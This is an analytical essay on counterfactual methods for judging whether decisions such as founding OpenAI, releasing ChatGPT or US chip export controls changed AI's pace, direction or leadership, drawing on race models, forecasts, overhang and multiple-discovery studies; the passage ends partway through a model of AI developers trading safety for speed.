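# Did particular decisions change the course of AI? Counterfactual assessments from the founding of DeepMind to chip export controls

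## Which decisions are in dispute, and what would it mean for one to have changed the course of AI?

After OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the largest technology companies spent 2023 openly racing to build and sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems that answer questions and write text. Some people think ChatGPT caused this race. Others think several companies were already close to releasing something similar, so ChatGPT only determined when it began.

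Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, has provided evidence for both sides. At a conference in 2025 he said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its own chatbot a few months later, according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*. That supports the view that ChatGPT only affected the timing. But after ChatGPT launched, Google's management declared a "code red" and Pichai moved several teams onto AI, which is what one would expect if ChatGPT changed Google's plans. In the longer quotation that NDTV printed, Pichai also conceded that Google's chatbot was not yet good enough for the public to accept it from Google, and fixing that could have taken much longer than a few months. He also has an obvious reason to say that Google was close behind, since he runs the company. Google released its chatbot, Bard, in March 2023, but it did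 so under pressure from ChatGPT, so the release date doesn't show how long Google would have taken otherwise.

Similar disagreements surround five other decisions. In order of date, the six are:

- 2010: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Google bought the company in 2014.
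- December 2015: Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers and engineers founded OpenAI, at first as a non-profit laboratory.
- 2021: Former OpenAI staff, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic, a rival company with safety as its stated purpose.
- October 2022: The US government restricted the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making such chips.
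- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public, free of charge.
- 17–21 November 2023: OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, and agreed to take Altman back within days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave.

Most of these decisions are causally linked. Without OpenAI, there would have been no ChatGPT, no board crisis, and no Anthropic in the form it took. According to Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), Google's purchase of DeepMind frightened Musk into joining Altman to start OpenAI as a rival. When the interviewer put this to Hassabis, he answered that "there's all these sort of butterfly effects that happen". If the account is right, the people who built and sold DeepMind share the credit or blame for ChatGPT, and adding up the effects of the six decisions separately would count some effects twice.

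### Pace, direction and who leads

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if a past event had gone differently. One example, from Collins's *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, is that if Suzy hadn't thrown the rock, the bottle wouldn't have shattered. Anyone who argues that a decision changed the course of AI relies on a counterfactual, stated or not, because they are comparing what happened with what would have happened without the decision. That imagined alternative is the baseline. Much of the disagreement about AI's history comes from people using different baselines without noticing.

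People also disagree because they have different effects in mind. A decision may change the pace of AI, which is how early a given capability arrives. It may change the direction, which includes what kind of AI companies build, the safety practices they follow, and how much openness and public attention there is. Or it may change which companies and countries are at the frontier. "Frontier" refers to both the most capable AI models at a given time and the laboratories that build them.

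A decision can change the lead, pace or direction of AI without changing all three. Suppose a team leaves Google for a new company and does the same work there, in the same year, that it would have done at Google. The lead has changed hands, but the pace and direction have not changed. Or suppose a company opens to the public a model that only its staff could use before. The capability already existed, but journalists, legislators and investors now know about it. That changes the direction of AI, and may also change the pace if the investors provide money.

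Money matters so much here because recent AI has advanced largely through scaling, which means improving models mainly by making them larger and training them on more data with more compute (the computing power used to train or run AI models). Where scaling works, a decision can speed up AI without adding any new ideas if it makes someone willing to pay for more chips. Hassabis told Fortune that compute was the main reason he thought a sale to Google would speed up DeepMind's work.

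### Why "X led to Y" does not show that Y needed X

Historians of AI can often document that one event led to another, but it is harder for them to show that the second would not have happened without the first. The political scientist Lebow (2000) points out in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* that "if x then y" does not imply "if not x, then not y", because something other than x may also cause y.

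Philosophers call a sharp version of this problem preemption. In one example, a second child, Billy, throws a rock just after Suzy does. Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, so her throw is clearly the cause. Yet if she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a second later. David Lewis published the best-known counterfactual theory of causation in 1973 and later revised it heavily in response to doubts about how it handled preemption, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*.

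So the two camps in the ChatGPT dispute may both be right. ChatGPT can have caused the race that took place, in the same sense that Suzy broke the bottle, even if Google or another company was ready to start one slightly later. The remaining disagreement is about how much later. "It would have happened anyway" could describe a delay of three months or of four years, and these would have very different consequences for everyone affected.

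### Two senses of contingency

People who think that a decision mattered often call the outcome contingent, a word with two meanings that are easily confused. *Replaying Life's Tape* (Beatty 2006) distinguishes them while examining the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's argument that evolution would turn out differently if it could be rerun. An outcome is contingent in the sense of causal dependence if a different earlier state would have led to a different outcome. It is contingent in the sense of unpredictability if the same earlier state could have led to several outcomes. Beatty illustrates an outcome without causal dependence with a marble that comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl wherever inside the rim it starts.

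Unpredictability and dependence on a decision call for different evidence, because an outcome can have either without the other. In October 2022 perhaps nobody could have named the company that would produce the first hugely popular chatbot, or the month, but many routes may have led to a popular chatbot by the middle of the decade. When a government forbids the sale of a chip, the fall in legal sales depends on the rule, and anyone could have predicted it. Accounts of AI companies often include testimony that the people involved were astonished by an outcome. This testimony bears only on whether the outcome was unpredictable, not on whether it depended on the decision.

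The butterfly effect, which Hassabis mentioned, also illustrates the difference between the two senses. In the textbook example, a butterfly flaps its wings in Brazil and a month later a tornado strikes Texas that would not have occurred without the flap. But *Causation Beyond Manipulation* adds that, according to the mathematics of chaos, the probability of the tornado is the same with or without the flap. If the sale of DeepMind led to OpenAI only in this way, a history should record the sale but give it little weight as an explanation. The more interesting claim is that the sale made a well-funded rival to Google more likely, which can be debated using evidence about Musk's motives and who else might have funded such a rival.

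Contingency also comes in degrees. *Historical contingency* proposes measuring it by how much an outcome would shift with small changes in initial conditions. At the other end of the scale, according to *Contingentism and Inevitabilism in History of Science*, an outcome is inevitable if all or most possible paths lead to it, even if chance is real.

The degree can change with time, as it did in an experiment that Beatty describes in a later essay, *Replaying Life's Tape - No Miracles Required*. The biologist Richard Lenski and colleagues grew twelve identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli* under identical conditions that included citrate, a nutrient the bacteria could not use. None had evolved the ability to use it after 30,000 generations, but one had by 31,500. The team had frozen samples every 500 generations, so it could thaw that population's ancestors and rerun their evolution.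 The ability appeared repeatedly in those reruns. An outcome that was rare from the common starting point had become likely from a later one. The starting point also matters in the ChatGPT dispute. If Pichai is right about how near Google was, a rerun from October 2022 would usually produce a race among chatbots within a year or two, but a rerun from 2010 might not.

### Rules for imagining a different past

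Nobody can rerun the history of the technology industry from 2010. Historians and political scientists face the same difficulty with wars and revolutions, and some of them have tried to set rules that separate careful counterfactuals from idle ones. The best-known rules are the six criteria that Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin published in 1996. *Squeezing Water out of Stones* (Virmajoki, 2020) quotes and criticises all six.

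Tetlock and Belkin first ask that a counterfactual specify exactly what changes and which outcome the change is supposed to affect. "Without OpenAI, AI would be different" fails this test because almost any change in 2015 would make AI different in some respect. "Without OpenAI, no company would have released a comparable chatbot before 2025" is specific enough that it could be wrong.

The change should also be compatible with the reasoning that leads from it to the outcome. The standard example of a failure is the economic historian Robert Fogel's argument that America would have grown almost as fast without railroads, because inventors would have produced the car engine sooner. Jon Elster objected that a society able to build cars that early would have built railroads too. An argument that Google would have built giant language models without OpenAI, because OpenAI's results had shown that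 they worked, would fail in the same way, since it relies on results that would not exist without OpenAI.

The next rule, minimal rewrite, is to alter as few established facts as possible. Lebow's model case is the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. The first attempt that day failed, and the second succeeded because the archduke's car took a wrong turn and stopped in front of the assassin. If the car had stayed on its route, the archduke would have lived. Lebow puts "miracle" counterfactuals at the other extreme, such as a Cold War without nuclear weapons, which would require rewriting decades of physics. These can help test a theory, but they cannot show that history nearly went another way.

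The remaining criteria require that the reasoning fit well-established theory and statistics, and that it have implications one can check against other cases. Chronology alone can rule out some claims. Hassabis told Fortune that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, started the modern AI era, "including things like OpenAI", whose founders watched the match. OpenAI had announced itself three months before that match, so AlphaGo may have influenced what OpenAI did next, but the match cannot be why it was founded.

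Theory is more troublesome because each school of thought can supply its own favourite counterfactuals, which Tetlock and Belkin themselves found disturbing. Lebow doubts that the social sciences have any theory settled enough to be used to judge between them. For example, a person who believes that competition drives technology will conclude that someone else would have done any founder's work. In a survey that Lebow reports, the international relations specialists who most favoured general theories were also the most likely to argue that, after a diversion, later events would have pushed history back onto its old course. Two historians whom Lebow cites make this kind of argument about the Spanish Armada. They think that it could have conquered England in 1588 and that Spain would soon have lost it again. Such arguments can be correct, but they need evidence for the return to course as well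 as for the diversion.

Claims that depend on a long chain of events also deserve suspicion. The claim that AI would now be years behind if DeepMind had not been sold needs at least five links: Musk and Altman do not found OpenAI; nobody else trains comparable models by 2022; no other chatbot becomes a sensation soon afterwards; investment therefore stays low; and low investment delays the frontier by years. If each link has an even chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chain holds with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. Lebow does the same calculation for a fanciful story about Mozart, but he also warns that a low probability for one alternative does not make the actual course inevitable, because many other alternatives existed.

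Readers are also biased. People who know how a story ended tend to forget how uncertain it once looked, and this hindsight bias favours the view that everything would have happened anyway. Vivid detail has the opposite effect. Tetlock and Lebow asked three groups of experts how inevitable the course of the Cuban missile crisis was. The first group received no prompts, the second was given three moments at which the crisis might have turned, and the third was given the same moments with arguments for why each turn was plausible. The more of this material the experts received, the more contingent they judged the crisis to be. Profiles of founders, which are full of near misses and chance dinners, probably affect readers in much the same way.

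### Two versions of "no OpenAI"

The choice of baseline can determine the answer before anyone looks at the evidence. For example, "Suppose OpenAI had never existed" can mean that its founders did other work or that they did not exist.

In one baseline, OpenAI is never founded and its founders do other work. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, was a researcher at Google in 2015 and might well have stayed. Altman would have kept running a fund for start-ups. Musk would still have feared Google's dominance and had the money to oppose it, perhaps through another laboratory a year or two later. The field therefore keeps nearly all its talent, and OpenAI's effect on the pace of AI is whatever the founders achieved together beyond what they would have achieved apart. That effect could be large if OpenAI was unusually willing to bet on scaling, and small otherwise. The effect on who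 leads is easier to judge, because without OpenAI, Google would have kept a leading researcher and lacked its main challenger.

If the founders do not exist, Google does not gain them as employees, and everything they would have done in any other job is lost too. The delay to AI is therefore probably longer, and OpenAI looks more important, than on the other baseline. A world without Sutskever may also lack AlexNet, the image-recognition program he created with two others, which in 2012 led much of the field to take up neural networks, the kind of software on which current AI rests. The comparison would then measure the effect of much more than founding a company in 2015.

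The minimal-rewrite rule clearly favors the first version, which only requires a few people to have declined an invitation. That version also fits the question better because it isolates a decision, whereas the second measures the worth of several people's whole careers.

Even so, the first version is incomplete until someone settles why the founders did other work, and theorists disagree on this point. Virmajoki would remove only the event and leave everything else unchanged. He gives the example of his breakfast. If there had been no oatmeal in the kitchen, he would have eaten bread. If the oatmeal was missing because he had not gone shopping, there would have been no bread either, but he treats the likeliest reason for its absence as a separate question. Lebow replies, in effect, that removing a single event is unrealistic, because whatever removes it usually changes others. If Richard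 Nixon had been president in 1962, he might have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but he would probably have overthrown Fidel Castro in 1961, so there would have been no missiles to bomb.

For OpenAI the difference matters in practice, because what happened next would have depended on why it was never founded. If Musk and Altman had merely quarrelled over terms in 2015, Google would still have owned DeepMind, and the motive for founding a rival would have remained. If DeepMind had stayed independent and they had therefore felt no need for a rival, Google, the company best placed to take OpenAI's place, would have been weaker and less able to do so.

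## How can the effect of one decision be estimated?

Two people can agree on a baseline and still disagree about how many months separate it from what happened. Four methods can estimate the gap: modeling the race between labs as a set of independent arrivals, timing how long rivals took to catch up, comparing events with forecasts made beforehand, and looking for breaks in long trends. All four mainly measure pace. Direction has no natural unit, so estimates of it are usually given in words rather than numbers.

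### Independent arrivals

Suppose several labs are pursuing the same result, and each has a fixed chance of reaching it in any given month, regardless of what the others do or how long it has been trying. Economists have modelled patent races this way since Loury (1979) and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), according to *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024). If a lab succeeds at a rate of r per year, its probability of success by year t is 1 − e^(−rt), the formula in *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018), and it waits 1/r years on average. A lab with a rate of 0.25 a year has about a 2 percent chance each month and would need four years on average if it worked alone.

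Because a success by any lab ends the wait, the labs' rates can be added together. The average wait for the first success is therefore 1/(r₁ + r₂ + …). Four labs, each with a rate of 0.25 a year, have a total rate of 1 a year, so the average wait is 12 months. Without one of them, the total rate is 0.75 and the average wait is 16 months, so the fourth lab brings the result forward by 4 months on average.

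Historians also know which lab came first. If the counterfactual removes that lab, the other three would have needed another 16 months on average after its success, because their chances don't depend on how long they have been trying.

The 4 months and the 16 months both measure the effect of removing the same lab. The 16 months applies if the lab would have come first, and the 4 months is the average over all possible outcomes of the race. Before the race, the lab has a one-in-four chance of coming first. In the other three quarters of cases, someone else gets there before it and removing it changes nothing, so the average is ¼ × 16 + ¾ × 0 = 4 months. The same calculation gives much larger figures when one lab holds 70 percent of the total rate.

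| Months | Four equal labs | One lab with 70% of the total rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average wait with every lab | 12 | 12 |
| Average wait without the lab in question | 16 | 40 |
| Average delay from removing it, judged before the race | 4 | 28 |
| Further wait for the others, given that it came first | 16 | 40 |

Someone deciding whether to fund a new lab should use the average delay, because the lab may lose, but someone asking afterwards what difference the winner made should use the further wait. A lab's win is also evidence about the rates, which nobody can observe. If a historian thought it equally likely that a lab held 25 or 70 percent of the total rate, learning that it won should raise the probability of the higher figure from 50 to about 74 percent.

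Even someone who knew every rate could not say how long the world would have waited in a particular case. If the average further wait is 16 months, half the waits end within about 11 months, and about one in ten lasts more than three years.

A lab's fame or market value is a poor guide to its effect on the pace of AI, because the reward for winning a race differs from the value of speeding up its result. *Distributional Competition* (2026) explains that in a winner-take-all patent race, each firm values the whole prize, while a planner acting for society would value only how much sooner the invention arrives than it would have from rivals.

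The main weakness of this method is that it assumes labs work independently. Labs buy the same chips, read the same papers and hire each other's staff. When cheaper compute brings all of them close to a result at once, the runners-up are probably only a little behind the winner, and the 16-month estimate is too long. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) mentions another shared input, a common ancestor paper that can lead several teams to make the same discovery separately. The fixed monthly chance is also unrealistic, because a lab nine months into a one-year project is more likely to finish in the next month than a lab that has yet to start.

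Removing a lab would also change the labs that remain. If its researchers had joined the other three and done equally good work there, the total rate would still be 1 a year and the average delay would be zero. But losing a competitor could also slow the remaining labs. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that choose how much of their compute to use for research during a future period in which AI goes from automating coding to surpassing human scientists in every field. Two competing labs take 27.7 months to get through this period, three take 18, and four take 14.6. The labs in the model don't learn from one another. They speed up because each additional rival increases how much a lab loses by being late, which leads them to put more compute into research. Four labs already put in as much as they can, so a fifth makes no difference. These figures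 illustrate a scenario and are not estimates for real companies. But if real labs behave at all like this, the loss of one competitor slows the others, and a calculation with fixed rates understates the delay.

### How long rivals took to catch up

The replication lag is the time it took a second lab to match the first. Unlike the rates in the arrivals model, it can be looked up, and it appears to measure the further wait directly. To calculate it, an analyst chooses a capability, decides what counts as a match, dates both events and subtracts.

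The answer depends a lot on what counts as catching up and which starting date is used. OpenAI published GPT-3, then an unusually large language model, in May 2020. According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later, but Meta took 23 months to release a model as good as GPT-3 that outside researchers could obtain. Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, guesses that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019 and held back the paper. Counting from then, DeepMind took 14 months.

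Even when dated perfectly, the lag before rivals match a lab's success is usually shorter than the further time they would have needed without it, because of the demonstration effect. Once one lab has shown that something works or sells, its rivals can justify the expense to their managers and investors, and they can often copy part of the method. In the example of four equal labs, suppose the winner's success doubles the combined rate of the other three from 0.75 to 1.5 a year. They will then match it after 8 months on average, when without the demonstration they would have needed 16. A historian who takes the 8-month lag as the measure of the winner's effect will underestimate it by half.

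Cottier's best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90 percent interval from one month to 18. Adding that to the seven-month lag suggests that DeepMind would have needed about 13 months without that knowledge, or anything from eight to 25. The evidence is thin. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told Cottier that colleagues had started scaling up language models soon after Irving joined in October 2019, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier could not tell whether rivals were reacting to inside knowledge, to the published paper, or to the excitement after people began posting GPT-3's output on Twitter. The difference matters for a counterfactual because OpenAI could have built the model without publicising it.

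Lags can also be too long to be a good estimate of a decision's effect. A rival may lose interest in matching a result once the leader has taken the market, or it may keep its own version secret for a while. Cottier believes such secrecy is not uncommon.

The cleanest evidence would come from a discovery that almost everyone ignored. Gregor Mendel published the laws of heredity in 1866, and several other scientists found them again decades later. Almost nobody had noticed Mendel's paper, so his example did not shorten the lag. A commenter in the online discussion *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries* cites Mendel to argue that, unless a discovery was ignored in this way, it is hard to verify that nobody else was close to making it. The commenter adds that, because it was ignored, Mendel's work seems to have made little difference. Major AI results attract attention within days,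 so they are unlikely to provide this kind of evidence.

### Forecasts from before the event

A forecast made before there was anything to imitate avoids the demonstration effect. If experts in 2019 expected a capability in 2022 and a lab delivered it in 2020, the lab may have brought it forward by two years.

For many milestones nobody wrote down a suitable forecast. Cottier had to reconstruct what experts would have expected just before GPT-3, and did so in three ways:

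- Extending the average trend in training compute gives June 2022 for a model of GPT-3's size, 25 months after the real one.
- Language models often used about ten times as much compute as the trend predicted. Allowing for that gives July 2020, a delay of only two months.
- A researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety lab thought that GPT-3 had probably pushed other labs in this direction about a year early.

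Cottier gave these estimates weights of 30, 50 and 20 percent, for a combined figure of 11 months and a 90 percent interval of five to 17 months. The combined figure depends heavily on the weights because the estimates range from two months to more than two years. Cottier attributes the surprise to OpenAI's willingness to spend more on compute than its rivals, which is something a decision could change.

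But forecasters can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the decision. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, were the furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and by a small margin. What they promised within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

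Some of the errors were very large. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one such problem in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed that by July.

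No single decision is likely to explain errors in so many areas. Todd attributes some of the errors to faulty extrapolation. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also did not appreciate that on a logarithmic scale, a rise in a test score from 2 to 4 percent is as large as one from 10 to 20 percent.

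When forecasters generally underestimate progress by this much, a surprise is weak evidence that the decision behind it made a difference. Most capabilities in this period would have arrived earlier than forecast whoever had built them. Whether a capability counts as early also depends on the forecaster. The AI of 2025 and 2026 came earlier than superforecasters expected but later than in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI progresses extremely fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75 percent.

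An analyst can partly correct for this by checking how wrong the same forecasters were about things the decision could not have affected. If they predicted that those things would happen a year later than they did, a capability that arrives a year ahead of their forecast needs no special explanation, but one that arrives three years ahead might.

A forecast used as a baseline must also predate the decision. A 2019 forecast was made after OpenAI was founded, so it cannot serve as the baseline for a world without OpenAI. That would require a forecast from before December 2015, and forecasts are less reliable over longer periods.

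### Trend breaks and comparison groups

Forecasting by extending a long trend relies less on anyone's opinion. The analyst picks a measure, fits a line to the years before the decision, extends the line, and checks whether the later points lie further from it than the earlier points did.

GPT-3's size alone does not establish that OpenAI changed the trend in compute, because earlier systems had also been far above it. GPT-3 used a little more than ten times as much compute as the average trend predicted for its date. According to Cottier's figures, Google's chatbot Meena had been about ten times above the same trend four months earlier, and a Google translation system had been more than 300 times above it in 2016.

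A technology's rate of progress can also change for internal technical reasons. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a 2023 AI Impacts survey by Jeffrey Heninger, includes a graph of optical fibre performance that rises steadily, stalls, and then rises rapidly back to its earlier trend. This happened because most new generations of cable required one major design change, but the move from the third generation to the fourth required three at once, so it came later and brought a bigger improvement. Record energies in particle accelerators also rose in steps, as new designs replaced ones that had reached their limits. If someone had founded a famous fibre company just before the jump in performance, the graph would have seemed to show that the company caused it.

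A smooth trend in compute doesn't prove that no decision mattered. DeepMind and OpenAI built many of the largest models of the past decade, so their decisions helped sustain the trend. The trend alone doesn't show how compute would have grown without those decisions.

Comparison groups help separate a decision's effect from causes that affect everyone. Suppose a new rule restricts the chips that one country's labs can buy, and the annual growth of their compute falls from 100 to 40 percent while growth elsewhere falls from 100 to 80 percent. The slowdown elsewhere suggests that the restricted labs would have lost 20 of the 60 percentage points without the rule, so the rule may explain the other 40.

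This subtraction works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount and the rule did not affect the comparison group. Both conditions are doubtful in AI. Labs in different countries copy each other's methods, and chips that one country cannot buy may go to its rivals, so the comparison group may gain from the rule. When a chatbot is released worldwide, there is hardly any unaffected group to compare.

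### Overhang

Even if one of these methods reliably showed that a model like GPT-3 would have arrived two years later without OpenAI, later models would not necessarily have been delayed by as much. Chips would have kept improving in the meantime, so the first lab to try in 2022 could have trained something larger than GPT-3 straight away. Unused capacity that builds up during a delay is called overhang, and it allows faster progress afterwards. An estimate of a decision's effect therefore needs to state the date it applies to, because a two-year delay in 2022 might have shrunk to a few months by 2026.

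In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do. If the labs cut the share of compute they use for research from 50 to 25 percent, the 18-month period stretches to 22.1 months, a delay of about four months. If compute did not grow, the delay would be about seven and a half months. Growth in compute therefore removes almost half of the delay, but only because Gan assumes that it continues at the same rate.

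How much of a delay the field actually makes up depends on what was limiting progress. If the main limit was the price of compute, a field that starts late has better chips and soon catches up. If progress depends on insights that people gain only by building and studying each generation of models, the field does not recover much of the lost time.

In a survey for AI Impacts, Heninger looked for overhang in other technologies to judge what would happen after a temporary ban on AI progress. Overhang would appear as steady growth, then an interruption with an outside cause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. Heninger found no good example in several hundred graphs, which came from a database with 135 entries and a collection of 21 case studies.

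The land speed record came closest. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and did not properly resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. Once somebody put one in a car, the record rose extremely fast for two years, then stalled again just short of the line that the records of the 1920s and 1930s had followed. Heninger also notes that few people put much money into land speed records, and that somebody might have built a jet car sooner if more had been at stake.

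Some readers of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* drew the opposite conclusion from similar cases. One commenter pointed to the treaty that limited the great powers' battleships between the world wars. Aircraft kept improving during that period, and by the commenter's count the American carrier fleet grew more than eightfold in strength during the Second World War. Heninger found a pattern resembling overhang for the US navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers, and the data were too poor to trust. Another commenter objected that the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan. The treaty limited the other great powers too, so the absence of the pattern in their navies counts against the treaty as the explanation, and the war with Japan is a more obvious cause.

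Heninger gives three reasons why overhang is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. A ban also destroys excitement about a technology, so investors leave and talented people train for something else. And if the technology accounted for much of the demand for its key input, that input improves more slowly while the ban lasts.

These reasons apply much more to a ban than to a lab that was never founded. If nobody had founded OpenAI, no law would have stopped Google from training language models, and researchers would have had no reason to leave the field. For most of the 2010s, video games paid for much of the progress in the graphics chips that AI used, so those chips would have improved almost as fast without OpenAI. I would expect overhang to have made up for more of a delay in that decade than Heninger's survey suggests. I would expect it to have made up for less of a delay to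 ChatGPT, because the boom that followed ChatGPT's release now pays for much of the progress in AI chips. Without that boom, labs would have had less spare hardware to help them catch up.

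## Why might competition have produced the same outcome anyway?

A structural explanation attributes an outcome to lasting conditions rather than to anyone's choice. In recent AI, chips kept getting cheaper, researchers published most of their methods, and several rich companies wanted the same product. If these conditions fully explain the outcome, another company would soon have replaced any that stayed out. Evidence for this kind of explanation long predates AI.

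### Inventions made more than once

Alexander Graham Bell applied for a patent on the telephone on 14 February 1876, a few hours before his rival Elisha Gray reached the patent office. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace independently worked out the theory of natural selection. In their 1922 paper "Are Inventions Inevitable?", the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made separately.

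The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. He had gone further in a 1961 paper, which according to *Classics in Historiography of Science* said that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", so a discovery that only one person makes is the exception that needs explaining. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death. Other scientists made the same discoveries again without knowing of his work.

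Merton still thought exceptional scientists mattered, because one genius could make discoveries that many lesser scientists would have taken longer to make between them. If so, losing a brilliant researcher would delay discoveries without preventing them.

Lists of duplicated discoveries can't show how common duplication is, because they leave out the discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to count both. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said that someone had beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were on average halfway through their projects, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 percent. Structural biologists deposit almost every protein model they complete in a single database, where 2.9 percent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. For US patents, the figure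 was about 0.02 percent.

If the chance that someone else will publish a given idea is 2 to 3 percent a year, the chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is 54 to 67 percent (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). On these figures, most discoveries would have taken more than 20 years to appear without the people who made them, which is nearly the opposite of Merton's view.

But most discoveries are minor, and far more people work on ideas that look important. The most popular group of proteins in the database drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If an idea has a 10 percent chance of being rediscovered each year, the probability that nobody has found it after 20 years falls to 12 percent.

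Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* covers about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. For 105 of them (55 percent), more than one person described a plausible version or seriously tried to build one, apparently without copying. For 72 (38 percent), more than one person succeeded or came close.

These figures suggest that more than one inventor usually works on an important problem, but without the winner, the invention could still have come much later. Potter's count includes Julius Lilienfeld, who applied to patent a transistor in 1926, although it almost certainly could not have worked with the materials of the time. Bell Labs applied for its own patent in 1948. In England and Scotland, inventors tried more than 30 times to build a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831. By contrast, Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959.

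Merton also noticed that records of multiple discoveries usually leave out the people who worked on the same problem and failed. As a result, nobody knows how many competent people must work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time. He warned that if their number falls far enough, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

Wars have occasionally separated scientists into groups, which provides a rough substitute for rerunning history. Clancy describes how the two sides in the First World War studied increasingly different topics each year. During the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer, then found that Soviet scientists had worked extensively on similar problems. However, it is not clear that American mathematics improved much overall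 when Soviet research became widely available after 1990. The most important ideas may have already spread between the two countries, or both sides may have found them independently.

Clancy concludes that ideas have a lot of redundancy when people can see their importance in advance, and much less when their importance becomes clear only later. After November 2022, anyone could see that a good chatbot was valuable. In 2019, far fewer people believed that it was worth spending millions of dollars on a larger language model. The structural explanation is therefore more convincing for the AI of 2024 than for the AI of 2020.

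The largest test of Merton's theory supports it only in part. Li and colleagues selected 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced the work they built on, and grouped those that had displaced the same earlier paper. Merton's mathematical model treats discoveries as independent events that follow a Poisson distribution, in which very large groups are extremely rare. Li and colleagues found many more large groups than the model predicts. They still conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable, but they define "the same discovery" broadly. They treat Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's work on the structure of DNA as independent of James Watson and Francis Crick's, although Watson and Crick had used X-ray data from Franklin's group.

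Another of their examples is Alonzo Church, who reached much the same result about the limits of mathematics as Alan Turing, and slightly earlier. Church used an abstract notation for functions, whereas Turing imagined a machine. Li and colleagues remark that Church's framework could have become dominant and science would still have advanced. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, the writer Kevin Kelly similarly says of technology in general that an invention can be inevitable although its details are not. If that holds for AI, competition could have guaranteed a capable chatbot without determining who could use it, what it would refuse to do, or how carefully its makers tested it.

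### Why rivals hurry

Competition may also affect how much care companies take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams race to create the first powerful AI.

Each of n teams has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

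A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. The teams don't care who wins when e is 0, and regard a rival's success as no better than a disaster when e is 1. If the maximum capability, μ, is large, skill mostly decides the race, but if it is small, a team can gain a lot by taking fewer precautions.

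Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a rival. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, safety falls as the number of teams rises.

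The table gives the chance of a disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

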